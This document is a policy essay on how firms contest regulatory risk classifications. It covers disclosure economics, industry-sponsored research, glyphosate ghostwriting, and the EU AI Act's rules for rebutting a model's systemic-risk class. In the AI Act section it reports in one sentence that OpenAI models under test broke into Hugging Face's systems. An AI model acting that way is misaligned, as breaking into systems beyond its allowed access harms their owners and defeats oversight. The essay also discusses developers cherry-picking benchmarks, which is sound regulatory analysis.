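| Non-medical brain stimulators in class III | The cited sources did not support the listed side effects | The Commission ordered a full review and kept the class |

Only the pitch companies exposed an error that was both large and clearly scientific. The solubility figure in the regulator's own file contradicted the calculation. The titanium dioxide companies exposed an omission that could have changed the result, but nobody has shown what the right density would have been. MetLife mainly exposed gaps in the Council's reasoning. The Council might have been able to show that MetLife's failure would do serious damage, but it did not do the analysis. The critics of the brain-stimulator rule found that the Commission had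 misread its sources, which is a basic scientific error but does not show how risky the devices are.

These faults would have taken very different amounts of work to fix. The Council could have dealt with the likelihood of distress in a page admitting and defending its change of policy, but estimating MetLife's losses would have taken a serious study. The committee on titanium dioxide could have added a table of loadings at several densities and explained why it still trusted the study, perhaps by citing the measured clearance times. The Commission needed another method for pitch, such as tests on the pitch as a whole, because no explanation could have justified its calculation. For the brain stimulators, it needed the review it ordered only after the Ombudsman's inquiry.

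The titanium dioxide opinion also contains an example of good documentation. ANSES had given the Heinrich study a low reliability score because the researchers tested only females, at a single concentration that varied over time. The committee set out these objections and explained why it accepted the study anyway. The annulment was not based on any of these objections.

Requiring regulators to document everything would also have drawbacks. A company can submit thousands of pages and then search the decision for any point the regulator failed to answer. Regulators may respond by deciding more slowly or by promising less in their guidance. MetLife won largely because the Council had published a detailed method and then departed from it. Vaguer guidance might have helped the Council in court, but companies would have learned less from it about how to become safer.

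A regulator can limit the work by concentrating on the assumptions that could reverse its decision. Density was one of these for titanium dioxide, because plausible values could put the loading above or below 60 percent, and solubility was the one for pitch. Publishing the result under several values of such an assumption makes the decision harder to overturn and shows companies which measurements are worth making before they ask for a lower class.

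## What a firm's choice of evidence reveals

A company usually knows more about its product than the regulator does and chooses its evidence to win, so the regulator can learn something from the choice. How much it can learn depends on what else the company could have shown. The turbine owners declined to measure their emissions when EPA asked, although they could have done so. ReGen had a clinical trial of its knee implant but urged FDA's advisers to consider something else.

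### When silence is bad news

Economists worked out in the early 1980s why a seller with good evidence should publish all of it. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) describes a seller of boxes that each hold up to 100 apples. The seller knows how many are in each box and may keep quiet, but he cannot lie, because the buyer can count the apples later. If he says a box holds at least six, the buyer concludes that it holds exactly six, since a seller with seven would have said "at least seven" and charged more. If he says nothing, the buyer assumes the box is empty. He therefore does best to state the exact number, even when it is low. By the same reasoning, a factory that reports emissions of "under 100 tons" probably emits close to 100.

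Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, extended this to what he called persuasion games, in which an interested party, such as a regulated firm, selects data to influence a decision-maker, such as a regulator. If reporting costs nothing and the decision-maker can detect any withholding, the firm discloses everything relevant, because the decision-maker will assume the worst about whatever is missing.

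A firm's silence reveals less if the regulator doesn't know whether the firm has a result to report. Suppose 80 percent of safe products and 20 percent of unsafe ones pass a test, and the regulator considers a product equally likely to be safe or unsafe. If the regulator knows that the firm ran the test but reported no result, it can infer that the product failed, and the probability that the product is safe drops from 50 to 20 percent. But if the regulator thinks there is only an even chance that the firm ran the test, silence lowers the probability only to 40 percent. A firm that stays silent about a failed test then looks much like one that never tested, so it has little reason to disclose the result.

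Disclosure can also help competitors, who can read a public petition. A company may withhold good results if it values a lower risk classification less than the secrets it would reveal.

FDA's rule that petitioners must submit any unfavourable data they know of can also discourage a company from running a test that it expects to go badly. A regulator can avoid this problem by requiring the test, as EPA eventually did for 22 of the turbines.

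Grossman proposed a different remedy, the warranty, for cases where quality is expensive to verify. A promise to pay for breakdowns costs the maker of a reliable car little, so a maker that refuses to offer one probably expects breakdowns. The capital penalty for inaccurate trading models works in a similar way.

### One passing test out of five

A company that does report a result may have chosen it from several. The effect of this choice is easiest to see with a likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. In the test above, a safe product is four times as likely to pass as an unsafe one. If the odds that the product is safe were even before the test, a pass raises them to four to one, or an 80 percent probability.

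That calculation assumes that the company committed to a single test. Suppose instead that it can run five independent tests and show the regulator only one pass. A safe product will almost always pass at least one. An unsafe product fails all five with probability 0.8⁵, or 33 percent, so it passes at least one 67 percent of the time. The likelihood ratio drops to about 1.5, and the probability that the product is safe is only 60 percent.

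| Tests the company can run before showing one pass | Safe products with a pass to show | Unsafe products with a pass to show | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the product is safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 20% | 4.0 | 80% |
| 2 | 96% | 36% | 2.7 | 73% |
| 3 | 99% | 49% | 2.0 | 67% |
| 5 | Over 99.9% | 67% | 1.5 | 60% |
| 10 | Over 99.9% | 89% | 1.1 | 53% |

If the company ran five tests, reported all of them, and passed only one, the probability of safety would be below 2 percent. The regulator could see the same certificate from the same laboratory in each case, so the right conclusion depends on the results it has not seen.

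Milgrom studied a version of this problem where a buyer can take in only some of a seller's results. The seller shows the best ones, and the buyer allows for that. A regulator can also allow for this selection by asking for more passes. A safe product passes at least three tests out of five 94 percent of the time and an unsafe one 6 percent of the time, so three passes are much better evidence than one pass from a single test. But the regulator has to know that the company can run only five tests. If it could secretly run twenty, 79 percent of unsafe products would get at least three passes.

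Real tests are rarely fully independent. If all five use the same flawed method, repeating them gives an unsafe product fewer new chances to pass by luck, but three passes are also weaker evidence of safety. A company can also give itself five chances to pass within a single study by measuring five outcomes and reporting only the best.

### When companies stop testing and apply

Companies also choose when to stop testing. Henry and Ottaviani (2019), in *Research and the Approval Process*, modelled a company that pays for research, publishes the results as they arrive and gains equally from approval whether its product is good or bad. The company applies as soon as the evidence is just good enough to win approval, gives up if success looks too unlikely to justify the cost of more research, and otherwise keeps testing. A regulator should therefore expect many applications to only just meet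 its standard.

This freedom does less harm than it may seem to, as long as the company reports its failures. Suppose a regulator requires two more passes than failures on the 80/20 test, which gives odds of 16 to 1 that the product is safe. The company can keep testing until it reaches that lead. A safe product will eventually reach it, but an unsafe one has only a 1 in 16 chance of ever doing so, however many tests the company runs, because each failure reduces the lead. If the company could hide failures, every unsafe product would eventually reach it too.

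Henry and Ottaviani found that the regulator's behaviour affects how much research companies do. If a regulator can always ask for more evidence, it sets a high standard, and companies abandon promising products sooner. If it commits to a standard before the research begins, it does better to choose a slightly more lenient one, because companies will then keep going after early disappointments, and both sides gain. In their model, when research is very expensive, society can be better off letting the company decide when to make a single final request for approval. That conclusion depends on counting the company's profits as part of the benefit to society, which a regulator responsible for safety might not accept.

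In that model the company starts out knowing no more than the regulator. *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas* (Carpenter and Ting, 2007) instead gives the company private information about its product. Companies with the most favorable information and early results apply soonest, and the others test further or withdraw. The regulator can deter the worst products this way but cannot screen out those just below its standard. A higher cost of applying makes an application more credible, since a company with a poor product is less willing to pay it.

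Carpenter and Ting also predicted that, after a short period of testing, a regulator is more likely to approve bad products from companies that can test cheaply, which tend to be large. After a long period, the pattern reverses. Their analysis of new drugs submitted to FDA over 25 years supported this, but it was observational, so other differences between large and small companies could have contributed.

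Reclassification petitions are a selected sample for the same reasons. A company with a hopeless case usually does not file, and one with a strong case may not file either, because its competitors would share the benefit. The share of petitions FDA grants therefore does not measure what share of devices are in too high a class, or how strict FDA is. If FDA raised its standard and companies noticed, they would stop filing the weakest petitions, and the success rate might hardly change. Some refusals also reflect bad luck. The monkey study, for example, appeared only after the methanol petition was complete.

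### Who paid for the research

Most of the evidence on how sponsors influence results comes from medicine, where many groups with different funding study similar products. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017) combined 75 papers that compared company-funded studies of drugs and devices with other studies. Those papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. In the table, a ratio above 1 means the finding was more common in company-funded studies.

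| Finding | Ratio | 95% confidence interval | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results on effectiveness favour the product | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
| Results on harm favour the product | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
| Overall conclusions favour the product | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
| Blinding is satisfactory | 1.25 | 1.05 to 1.50 | 13 |
| Conclusions agree with the results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |

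A ratio of 1.27 means that if 60 percent of independent studies found a product effective, about 76 percent of company-funded studies would. The result for harm matters most for risk classification but is the least certain. It rests on only four papers, so company funding could make favourable findings on harm anywhere from a third less common to nearly three times as common.

Better study quality does not easily explain why company-funded studies give more favourable results. The review found that these studies were more often properly blinded, so that patients or doctors did not know who was receiving the product, but blinding normally makes exaggerated results less likely. The review found no difference in how the studies assigned patients or followed them up. Any advantage in quality may also be limited to trials. *Industry-supported meta-analyses compared with meta-analyses with non-profit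 or no support* found that company-supported summaries of other research were of lower quality on average. Forty percent of them recommended the new drug without reservation, compared with 22 percent of the others, though that difference could be due to chance.

Another explanation is that companies ask different questions. A company drops weak products before it pays for a large trial, and it can choose a dose, a patient group or a rival treatment that makes success likely. Every result may still be accurate. Cochrane concluded that its standard checks for bias could not explain the difference. That fits this explanation, because those checks mostly cover how well a study answers its question, not why someone chose it. The review also found no difference in selective reporting of outcomes, but that check can miss studies that a company never published.

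*Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* found that independent animal studies of statins, which are drugs that lower cholesterol, measured larger benefits than company-funded ones, so sponsorship does not always inflate results. A company deciding whether to pay for human trials has a reason to want accurate animal results, because it loses money if they raise false hopes. Yet 18 of 19 company-funded studies drew conclusions that favoured the drug, compared with 21 of 28 independent ones. Companies seem to have measured the effect cautiously but still described it in favourable terms.

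The gap can be much larger in reviews, where authors have more freedom to decide which studies count. *Relationship between Research Outcomes and Risk of Bias, Study Sponsorship* examined reviews of whether artificially sweetened drinks affect weight. Three of the four reviews sponsored by sweetener companies had favourable results, compared with one of the 23 without industry funding. Most reviews in both groups had serious weaknesses in method, so quality does not explain the gap. However, four sponsored reviews are too few to estimate its size.

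The law often requires companies to supply the data, so a regulator that ignored company-funded research would have little evidence to assess. Company funding is a better reason to examine how the company chose its research questions than to reject its findings.

### The glyphosate review

Readers can allow for a sponsor's influence only if they know about it. In 2000 the journal *Regulatory Toxicology and Pharmacology* published a review which concluded that Roundup, Monsanto's glyphosate-based weed killer, posed no health risk to people. The review listed three outside scientists as its authors, Gary Williams, Robert Kroes and Ian Munro. In 2017 a lawsuit made internal Monsanto emails public. In one, an employee suggested producing a new paper cheaply by "us doing the writing and they would just edit & sign their names", and recalled that Monsanto had handled the 2000 review that way.

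The journal retracted the review in November 2025, according to Retraction Watch's *Glyphosate safety article retracted eight years after Monsanto ghostwriting revealed in court* (2025). The researchers Alexander Kaurov and Naomi Oreskes had requested the retraction after finding that scientists and policymakers were still citing the review without criticism. The editor, Martin van den Berg, wrote that Monsanto employees had apparently helped write it without being credited as authors. He also objected that its conclusions on cancer relied on Monsanto's unpublished studies although others existed. Bayer, which now owns Monsanto, replied that the acknowledgements had thanked Monsanto's scientists for significant contributions. But the passage Bayer quoted mentions exposure assessments, discussions and "scientific support", which few readers would take to mean writing the article.

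The editorial *Retraction of the Landmark Glyphosate Safety Publication by Williams, Kroes and Munro* (Borgert, Abdollahi and colleagues, 2026) called for the journal to reverse the retraction. Its 66 signatories point out that the retraction notice identifies no scientific error. They say that the missing studies belonged to Monsanto's competitors, that the review disclosed this, and that later reviewers with access to all the studies reached similar conclusions. Helmut Greim, who led one of those later reviews, signed the editorial, and other signatories work for Dow Chemical or consultancies. The editorial accuses Kaurov and Oreskes of bias, partly because the Rockefeller Family Fund paid for their work.

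Both sides can be right on their main point. If Monsanto would have produced a favourable review whether or not glyphosate was safe, the review has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and is hardly evidence, so losing it is no evidence that glyphosate is dangerous. Any conclusion about safety then has to rest on the underlying studies, on which experts still disagree. The World Health Organization's cancer agency decided in 2015 that glyphosate probably causes cancer, a judgement about hazard, while regulators in many countries consider it safe when people use it as directed. PBS News' *Does this weed killer cause cancer?* (2026) traces the disagreement back at least two decades. A US government health institute published three more documents on glyphosate in November 2026, but Health Nerd's blog post *Glyphosate Still Probably Doesn’t Cause Cancer* (2026) argued that they contained no new data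 and that the existing data show little link with cancer.

The damage to regulation depends on whether agencies relied on the review or on the original studies. According to Borgert and colleagues, the European Food Safety Authority determined in 2017 that ghostwriting would not have changed its assessment. The New Lede's *Citing “serious ethical concerns,” journal retracts key Monsanto Roundup safety study* (2025) reported that EPA said its next assessment would not use the retracted review. An EPA memo that *Mother Jones* obtained in 2026 makes that less reassuring. SEJ's *EPA Relied on Roundup Study After Learning Monsanto Was a “Ghost Writer”* (2026) summarises the magazine's report that EPA had known for nearly a decade that Monsanto had ghostwritten another influential paper, from 2013, but did not tell the public and continued to rely on it. Outsiders had no way to check whether EPA's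 scientists privately gave the paper less weight.

### Warning signs in a filing

Regulators usually cannot read a company's emails, but they can look for gaps in what it submits, such as an obvious test it never ran. Suppose a lower risk class is worth $20 million to a company, and passing a $1 million test is the only way to get it. If failing would cost nothing more, the company should run the test unless it puts its chance of passing below 5 percent, so a refusal suggests that it expects to fail. But a failed test can also drive away customers or help people who are suing. If failure would cost another $10 million, the company should refuse unless it puts its chance of passing above about 37 percent, which makes a refusal much weaker evidence of danger. A company may also skip a test because it would take years or expose patients to risks that an ethics committee would not allow.

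A change in what the company measures is more suspicious if it comes after the results. ReGen dismissed clinical outcomes only after its trial had failed. Companies also change their methods for good reasons, such as better science or advice from the regulator. The methanol petitioners raised their proposed safe level on the advice of EPA's own scientists, but anyone who saw only the old and new figures might have suspected manipulation. A dated plan, filed before the company sees any results, lets a regulator tell the two cases apart.

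Companies withhold raw data so often that doing so reveals little by itself. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* examined 409 prominent trials with industry funding and classed the data as available for only five. The results favoured the sponsor's product in 92 percent of the trials funded by industry alone and in 80 percent of those with mixed funding. Companies may have to protect patients' privacy or trade secrets, and some data belong to others, as Borgert and colleagues say of the glyphosate studies. A regulator can often meet these concerns by reading the data in confidence. If a company refuses even that, the innocent explanations become much less plausible.

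A company may argue about the law when it could have measured the risk. The turbine owners could have put instruments on their chimneys, whereas MetLife had no comparable way to measure how likely it was to fail. Legal arguments often cost little and are sometimes correct, as in the coal-tar pitch case. Lawyers also tend to raise every argument they have, so a legal challenge is weak evidence of what the company believes. A challenge submitted without measurements is stronger evidence, because a company with good measurements would normally submit them too.

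## How AI developers can contest a risk classification

The European Union's AI Act has two main risk classes that a developer may want to avoid, one for general-purpose models, such as the language models behind chatbots, and one for finished AI systems. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing on the law's timetable, explains that the Act regulates systems "according to the risks they pose" and models "according to their capabilities". This resembles the difference between risk and hazard. To contest a model's class, a developer mostly has to argue about what the model can do, whereas contesting a system's class means arguing about the job it does.

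### The presumption about large models

The stricter class, for models with systemic risk, covers those with "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Their developers must evaluate them, reduce the risks they pose, report serious incidents and protect them against cyberattacks. Open-source developers have an extra reason to avoid the class, because they would lose their exemption from some documentation duties.

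Under Article 51, a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). A common estimate of this total is six times the number of parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) times the number of pieces of text it trains on. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion pieces of text would need about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the threshold. With 120 billion parameters and the same amount of text, it would need about 1.1 × 10²⁵, and the presumption would apply.

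Those two models would probably have very similar abilities. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) call training compute an "imperfect proxy" for capability, but one that developers can estimate fairly easily.

The threshold is meant to identify the most advanced models, but it is a fixed number and those models keep improving. Unless the Commission uses its power to raise the threshold, the presumption will cover more and more models that are well behind the leaders. Their developers would then have good grounds to rebut it, although the Act describes a successful rebuttal as exceptional.

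### Rebutting the presumption

The European Commission's *Article 52* requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that its model will cross it. Developers reserve computing power before a large training run, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total in advance and notify it then if the estimate is above the threshold. A developer that expects to stay below the threshold must still keep track of the total, because later training of the same model adds to it.

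The developer may submit arguments that its model does not present systemic risks "due to its specific characteristics". The guidelines place the burden of production on the developer. The developer also has the burden of persuasion, because Article 52 requires the Commission to reject the arguments if they are not sufficiently substantiated and the developer has failed to demonstrate its claim.

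These arguments accompany the notification, so a developer may have to make its case before the model exists. Under the guidelines, developers can therefore submit forecasts of benchmark results as well as actual results. Suppose a developer's smaller models, trained with 10²³ and 10²⁴ operations, scored 40 and 52 percent on a test where the best models score 90. If the next tenfold increase also adds 12 points, a model trained with 10²⁵ operations should score about 64 percent. This forecast would be fairly good evidence that the model will not be among the most advanced, as long as the trend continues and the developer did not pick the test because its models do badly on it.

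The guidelines do not specify which benchmarks to use, so the Commission has to watch for this kind of selection. It strongly advises developers to supply information on other factors that affect capability, including the model's design, its training data and methods, and the tools it is likely to use. It also considers how far the training compute exceeds the threshold. With the same forecast, a developer whose model used 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations would have an easier case than one whose model used 10²⁶.

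Under its guidelines, the Commission will accept a developer's claim that a model lacks high-impact capabilities only if the arguments "manifestly" call into question the presumption that it has them. The word "manifestly" is not in Article 52, and the guidelines are not binding, so a developer that lost on this point could ask the EU courts to apply a lower standard.

A developer can also concede that its model is among the most capable but deny that it presents systemic risks. The guidelines give no example of such an argument that would succeed, and they rule out the most obvious one, because the Commission will not count existing or planned safeguards against misuse. Under US device law, by contrast, good controls can justify a lower class.

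The Commission reasons that a model with safeguards still poses risks, which the developer must keep assessing and reducing. There is also a good practical argument that if safeguards could take a model out of the class, its developer would no longer have the Act's duty to maintain them. But the rule gives developers no relief for excellent safeguards, and it may be hard to apply. Removing dangerous biology from the training data is arguably a safeguard, yet the guidelines list data curation among the facts that bear on capability. A developer that filters its data this way would do better to present test results showing what the model cannot do than to describe the filtering as a precaution.

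Before rejecting the arguments, the Commission must send the developer a draft decision, hear its response and give it access to the file. It must also give reasons for its final decision. Article 52 sets no deadline for that decision. Because the developer's duties continue in the meantime, it gains nothing from delay, unlike a financial company awaiting designation.

If the Commission accepts the arguments, the duties end when it informs the developer. The developer must notify the Commission again if the facts behind the decision change substantially, or if the decision turns out to have rested on seriously incomplete, incorrect or misleading information. The Commission can then reverse its decision. This makes an acceptance much safer for the public than the unconditional releases of AIG and Prudential, but only if the developer recognises and reports the change.

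### Designation and reassessment

The Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. It has to make the case that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. The criteria in Annex XIII include the model's size and benchmark results, and also its number of users, which the compute threshold does not measure.

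The developer may ask for a reassessment once six months have passed since such a designation. It must offer "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since the decision. If the Commission keeps the designation, the developer must wait another six months before asking again. A developer that believes the original decision was wrong needs to sue, because reasons that already existed at the time of the decision do not qualify.

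Article 52 gives this right to a reassessment only to developers whose models the Commission designated under Annex XIII, not to those whose models are in the class because of their compute. This gap is odd because a model classified by compute may fall behind the most advanced ones within a year or two. Its developer could still request a reassessment, but the Act does not oblige the Commission to consider the request.

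### Precedents from the Digital Markets Act

The EU has more experience with an almost identical rule in the Digital Markets Act, a 2022 law that places special duties on "gatekeepers". These are large online platform companies whose services are important gateways between businesses and consumers. The law presumes that a company is a gatekeeper if it is very large and one of its services has at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 business users a year in the EU. In wording that the AI Act repeats, it lets a company present "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that, exceptionally, it is not a gatekeeper.

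| | Digital Markets Act | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Basis of the presumption | Financial size and numbers of users | Training compute above 10²⁵ operations |
| Time to notify | Two months | Two weeks |
| Who must rebut it | The platform company | The model developer |
| If the arguments seem strong | The Commission may open a market investigation, which it aims to finish in five months | The Commission accepts or rejects them, with no deadline |
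| When the duties begin | Six months after designation | When the model meets the condition |

The word "manifestly" comes from the Digital Markets Act, where it is part of a test for deciding which cases deserve a closer look. If a company's arguments manifestly call the presumption into question, the Commission can open a full investigation, in which it collects evidence from competitors and customers. The AI Act has no such second stage, so the Commission uses the test to decide the whole case.

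Microsoft and Apple have both rebutted the presumption. In September 2023 the Commission immediately accepted that Microsoft's email service, Outlook.com, had enough users but was not an important gateway. It investigated Microsoft's Bing search engine, Edge browser and advertising service, as well as Apple's iMessage, and in February 2024 decided not to designate any of the four. Microsoft had argued that its services were small compared with Google's. Apple had argued that iMessage was small compared with rival messaging services and that people used it for personal conversations, not to deal with businesses.

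ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, also argued that it was a smaller challenger to its rivals, Meta and Google. It said that most of its market value came from its business in China and that TikTok's users also used other platforms. The Commission still designated it in September 2023, and the EU's General Court upheld the designation in *ByteDance v Commission* (2024). The court held that arguments must call the presumption into question with a high degree of plausibility, and that ByteDance's did not. TikTok had quickly grown to about half the size of Facebook and Instagram, and it had kept growing after Meta and Google launched competing services. Young people also spent more time on it than on other social networks. ByteDance appealed to the Court of Justice.

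These cases differed partly in scale. Bing had a tiny share of searches after more than a decade on the market, whereas TikTok was large and catching up. An AI developer could argue as Microsoft did by showing that its model is far behind the leaders on many tests. The comparison has limits, because the Digital Markets Act concerns whether a company's position is durable, while the AI Act concerns what a model can do now. But a developer whose models are improving faster than its rivals' would probably have the same problem as ByteDance, especially if it relied on forecasts.

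Meta later got its Marketplace service out of the gatekeeper rules by restricting sales by businesses. In April 2025 the Commission found that the service had fallen below 10,000 business users. An AI developer cannot do the same, because it cannot reduce the computing it has already used to train a model.

### What the AI Office has asked for since August 2026

No developer is publicly known to have contested a systemic-risk classification, but one could have done so without outsiders noticing. The Commission must publish a list of systemic-risk models, but a model it released from the class would just be missing from the list. Article 52 does not require the Commission to publish a developer's arguments or its own reasons. FDA and EPA must disclose more when they decide on a petition.

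Developers may also have little reason to contest a classification. To make the main argument, a company must state in writing that its model is not among the best, which could embarrass it in front of customers and investors. The companies with the most advanced models could not honestly say this. A company somewhat behind them might save money on evaluations and incident reporting if it succeeded, but it has to comply while it waits for a decision.

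The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, test models, order changes and impose fines, according to 高's *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026). It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. In Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, a lawyer who represents model developers wrote that the Office expected developers to have checked whether their models meet the systemic-risk criteria. Developers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about their risk assessments, incident reports and other special duties. The requests went to more than 30 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to 虎嗅网's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026). The Commission has not published the full list, and the developers' answers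 are not public.

The requests followed an incident in which OpenAI models being tested broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company blog post. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that by late November the Commission was questioning both OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of the two companies as early as that month.

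These incidents suggest another way to contest the stricter duties. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, so a developer could argue that an unreleased model is not yet subject to the rules, however dangerous it is. The Commission partly answers this argument in its guidelines, which treat everything from the start of the main training run as the life of a single model. That answer is more convincing for a model the company is preparing to sell than for one it never intends to release. Neither side would need evidence about the model's risk to argue its case.

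### AI systems in listed high-risk uses

A company that builds products with AI is more likely to deal with the other class, high-risk AI systems. Some systems are high-risk because they are safety components of regulated products such as lifts. Others are high-risk because their use is listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas, including hiring, education, credit, policing and border control. Developers of high-risk systems must meet requirements on data quality, documentation, accuracy and human oversight.

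Article 6(3) exempts a system with a listed use if it is intended only for one of four limited jobs:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting school applications by grade level.
- It improves finished human work, for example by polishing a text someone has written.
- It looks for departures from earlier decision patterns, such as inconsistencies in a teacher's marks, and does not change the result without proper human review.
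- It prepares for an assessment, for example by finding the legal provisions relevant to a benefit claim.

A system that profiles people never qualifies. Profiling means using personal data to evaluate someone's work, health, reliability, behaviour or similar characteristics.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (May 2026) interpret these exemptions narrowly. Software that files visa documents into fixed folders could qualify, but not if it also labels them "useful" or "less useful", because the labels could influence the official who decides the case.

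Under the draft, most of the evidence that firms offer elsewhere is irrelevant. A system that does one of the four jobs is exempt even if some risk remains, and the draft allows no separate assessment of how dangerous a system is. Software that ranks job applicants would be high-risk because it evaluates people, even if the company showed that it had been used for ten years without complaint. The company needs evidence of what the system is for, such as its instructions, technical documents and sales materials.

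The draft also blocks some easy ways around the rules. A company cannot exempt a system just by requiring a person to approve its decisions. It cannot split a hiring tool into several harmless-looking parts if together they influence who gets the job. Forbidding high-risk uses in the terms of service is not enough if the company's advertising promotes them. These restrictions make sense because a company can write a disclaimer in minutes without changing what its customers do.

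The route for AI systems is much easier than the one for models because the developer decides for itself, without anyone's approval, whether an exemption applies. It has to document its reasoning and register the system in an EU database before selling it. A national authority can later demand the assessment, order the developer to comply with the high-risk rules, and fine it if it misclassified the system to avoid those rules. The developer has to produce the evidence, but it keeps the lower risk classification until an authority investigates.

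This arrangement depends on authorities finding the doubtful cases. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, made this slightly harder. Developers must still register exempted systems, a duty the Commission had proposed to abolish, but they no longer have to enter a short summary of the grounds for the exemption or list the member states where the system is available. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) compares the old and new texts and includes the wording of both items.

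The public entry still has to name the condition the developer relies on. A rejected job applicant might learn that a company considers its software to perform a "narrow procedural task" without learning why. An authority can still read the full assessment, but it has to know which one to request. Because the summary was short and developers must still write the full assessment, removing the summary saves very little work compared with the scrutiny lost.

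The regulation also narrowed the definition of a safety component to exclude AI used only for convenience, efficiency or quality control unrelated to safety, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. Manufacturers therefore have a reason to show how their products behave when the AI fails. Article 6(3) does not take this kind of evidence about risk into account.

The same regulation postponed the rules for the listed uses to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028. The guidelines do not appear to be final yet. According to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act high risk classification 2026*, a guide from a compliance company, the Commission accepted comments until 23 July and planned to adopt the final version by the end of 2026. It is too early to know how many developers will claim an exemption or how often authorities will disagree.

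### US actions against Anthropic

The United States has no comparable federal system for classifying models, but in 2026 the government acted against Anthropic under laws on exports and government suppliers. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners, to make the company withdraw its two most advanced models. The models became available again on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes this as part of a licensing system in practice. An executive order that month had called for voluntary government access to new models before release and disclaimed any licensing requirement.

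This was far faster than any of the reclassifications described earlier, but much less informative. The department does not appear to have published the evidence that made it act, the test it applied or its reasons for letting the models return. It is also unclear whether Anthropic showed that the models were less dangerous than officials feared, added safeguards or agreed to conditions. Each would set a different precedent, and other developers cannot tell which to follow. The Information reported that, in early November, the administration was still refusing to release information about its testing framework.

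The second dispute was about the company more than the capabilities of its models. Anthropic had asked for assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers that the government considers a threat to its systems. The government made two designations under different laws, and Anthropic challenged both.

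In August a federal court in California ruled that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. But on 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk.

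The two rulings are compatible in principle because they concern different laws and different questions. The California court looked at why the government had acted, while the appeals court accepted a claim about hazard, meaning what Anthropic could do. Any supplier that can update its own software has a similar ability, so that ability alone does not show that Anthropic was likely to misuse its access, or more likely to do so than its competitors. A stronger case against Anthropic would need evidence such as past interference with a customer's system, or a technical analysis of how the company could change a model already in military use. Anthropic could answer with evidence about who controls updates and whether the military can inspect or refuse them.

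Like MetLife, Anthropic won by attacking the government's decision rather than by presenting evidence of low risk. The California court's finding of retaliation does not settle whether Anthropic's models are safe for military use. The Next Web reported that on 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case it had lost. That ruling still stood in mid-November.

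## Evidence AI developers offer that a model is low risk

AI developers publish most of their evidence about risk when they release new models, outside any legal dispute. A system card describes the tests a developer ran on one model and what the developer concluded from them. A risk report covers all of a developer's models and its precautions. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google also sort their models into risk classes, each under a policy it wrote. These policies list dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and set the safeguards the company must have once a model has them. Each company therefore chooses the thresholds, runs the tests and judges the results.

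### Tests that a model fails

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers one model that the company offers in two forms. Fable is for general use and blocks risky requests about biology and cybersecurity. Mythos blocks fewer of them and is for vetted customers only. Anthropic determined that the model "does not cross the CB-2 threshold". A model crosses that threshold if a well-funded team could use it to develop a new chemical or biological weapon without recruiting one of the few world-leading specialists who can now do this.

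Much of the evidence is the opinion of experts who planned hypothetical attacks with the model's help. They rated the help from 0 to 4, where 4 is what a world-leading expert could offer, and nobody gave it a 4. The biologists' median rating was 2. Two chemists found the model comparable to a knowledgeable expert, while a third gave it 0. Reviewers reported that its answers rarely contained new ideas, included guesses at some quantities, and understated practical obstacles until someone challenged them. Experts can notice faults like these that an automated test would miss. But when three chemists disagree this much, the result depends heavily on whom the company asks. MCNAIR's outside review of the public evidence drew attention to the reliance on evaluations that need a lot of human work. As far as MCNAIR knew, Anthropic's newest automated test for the threshold dated from May.

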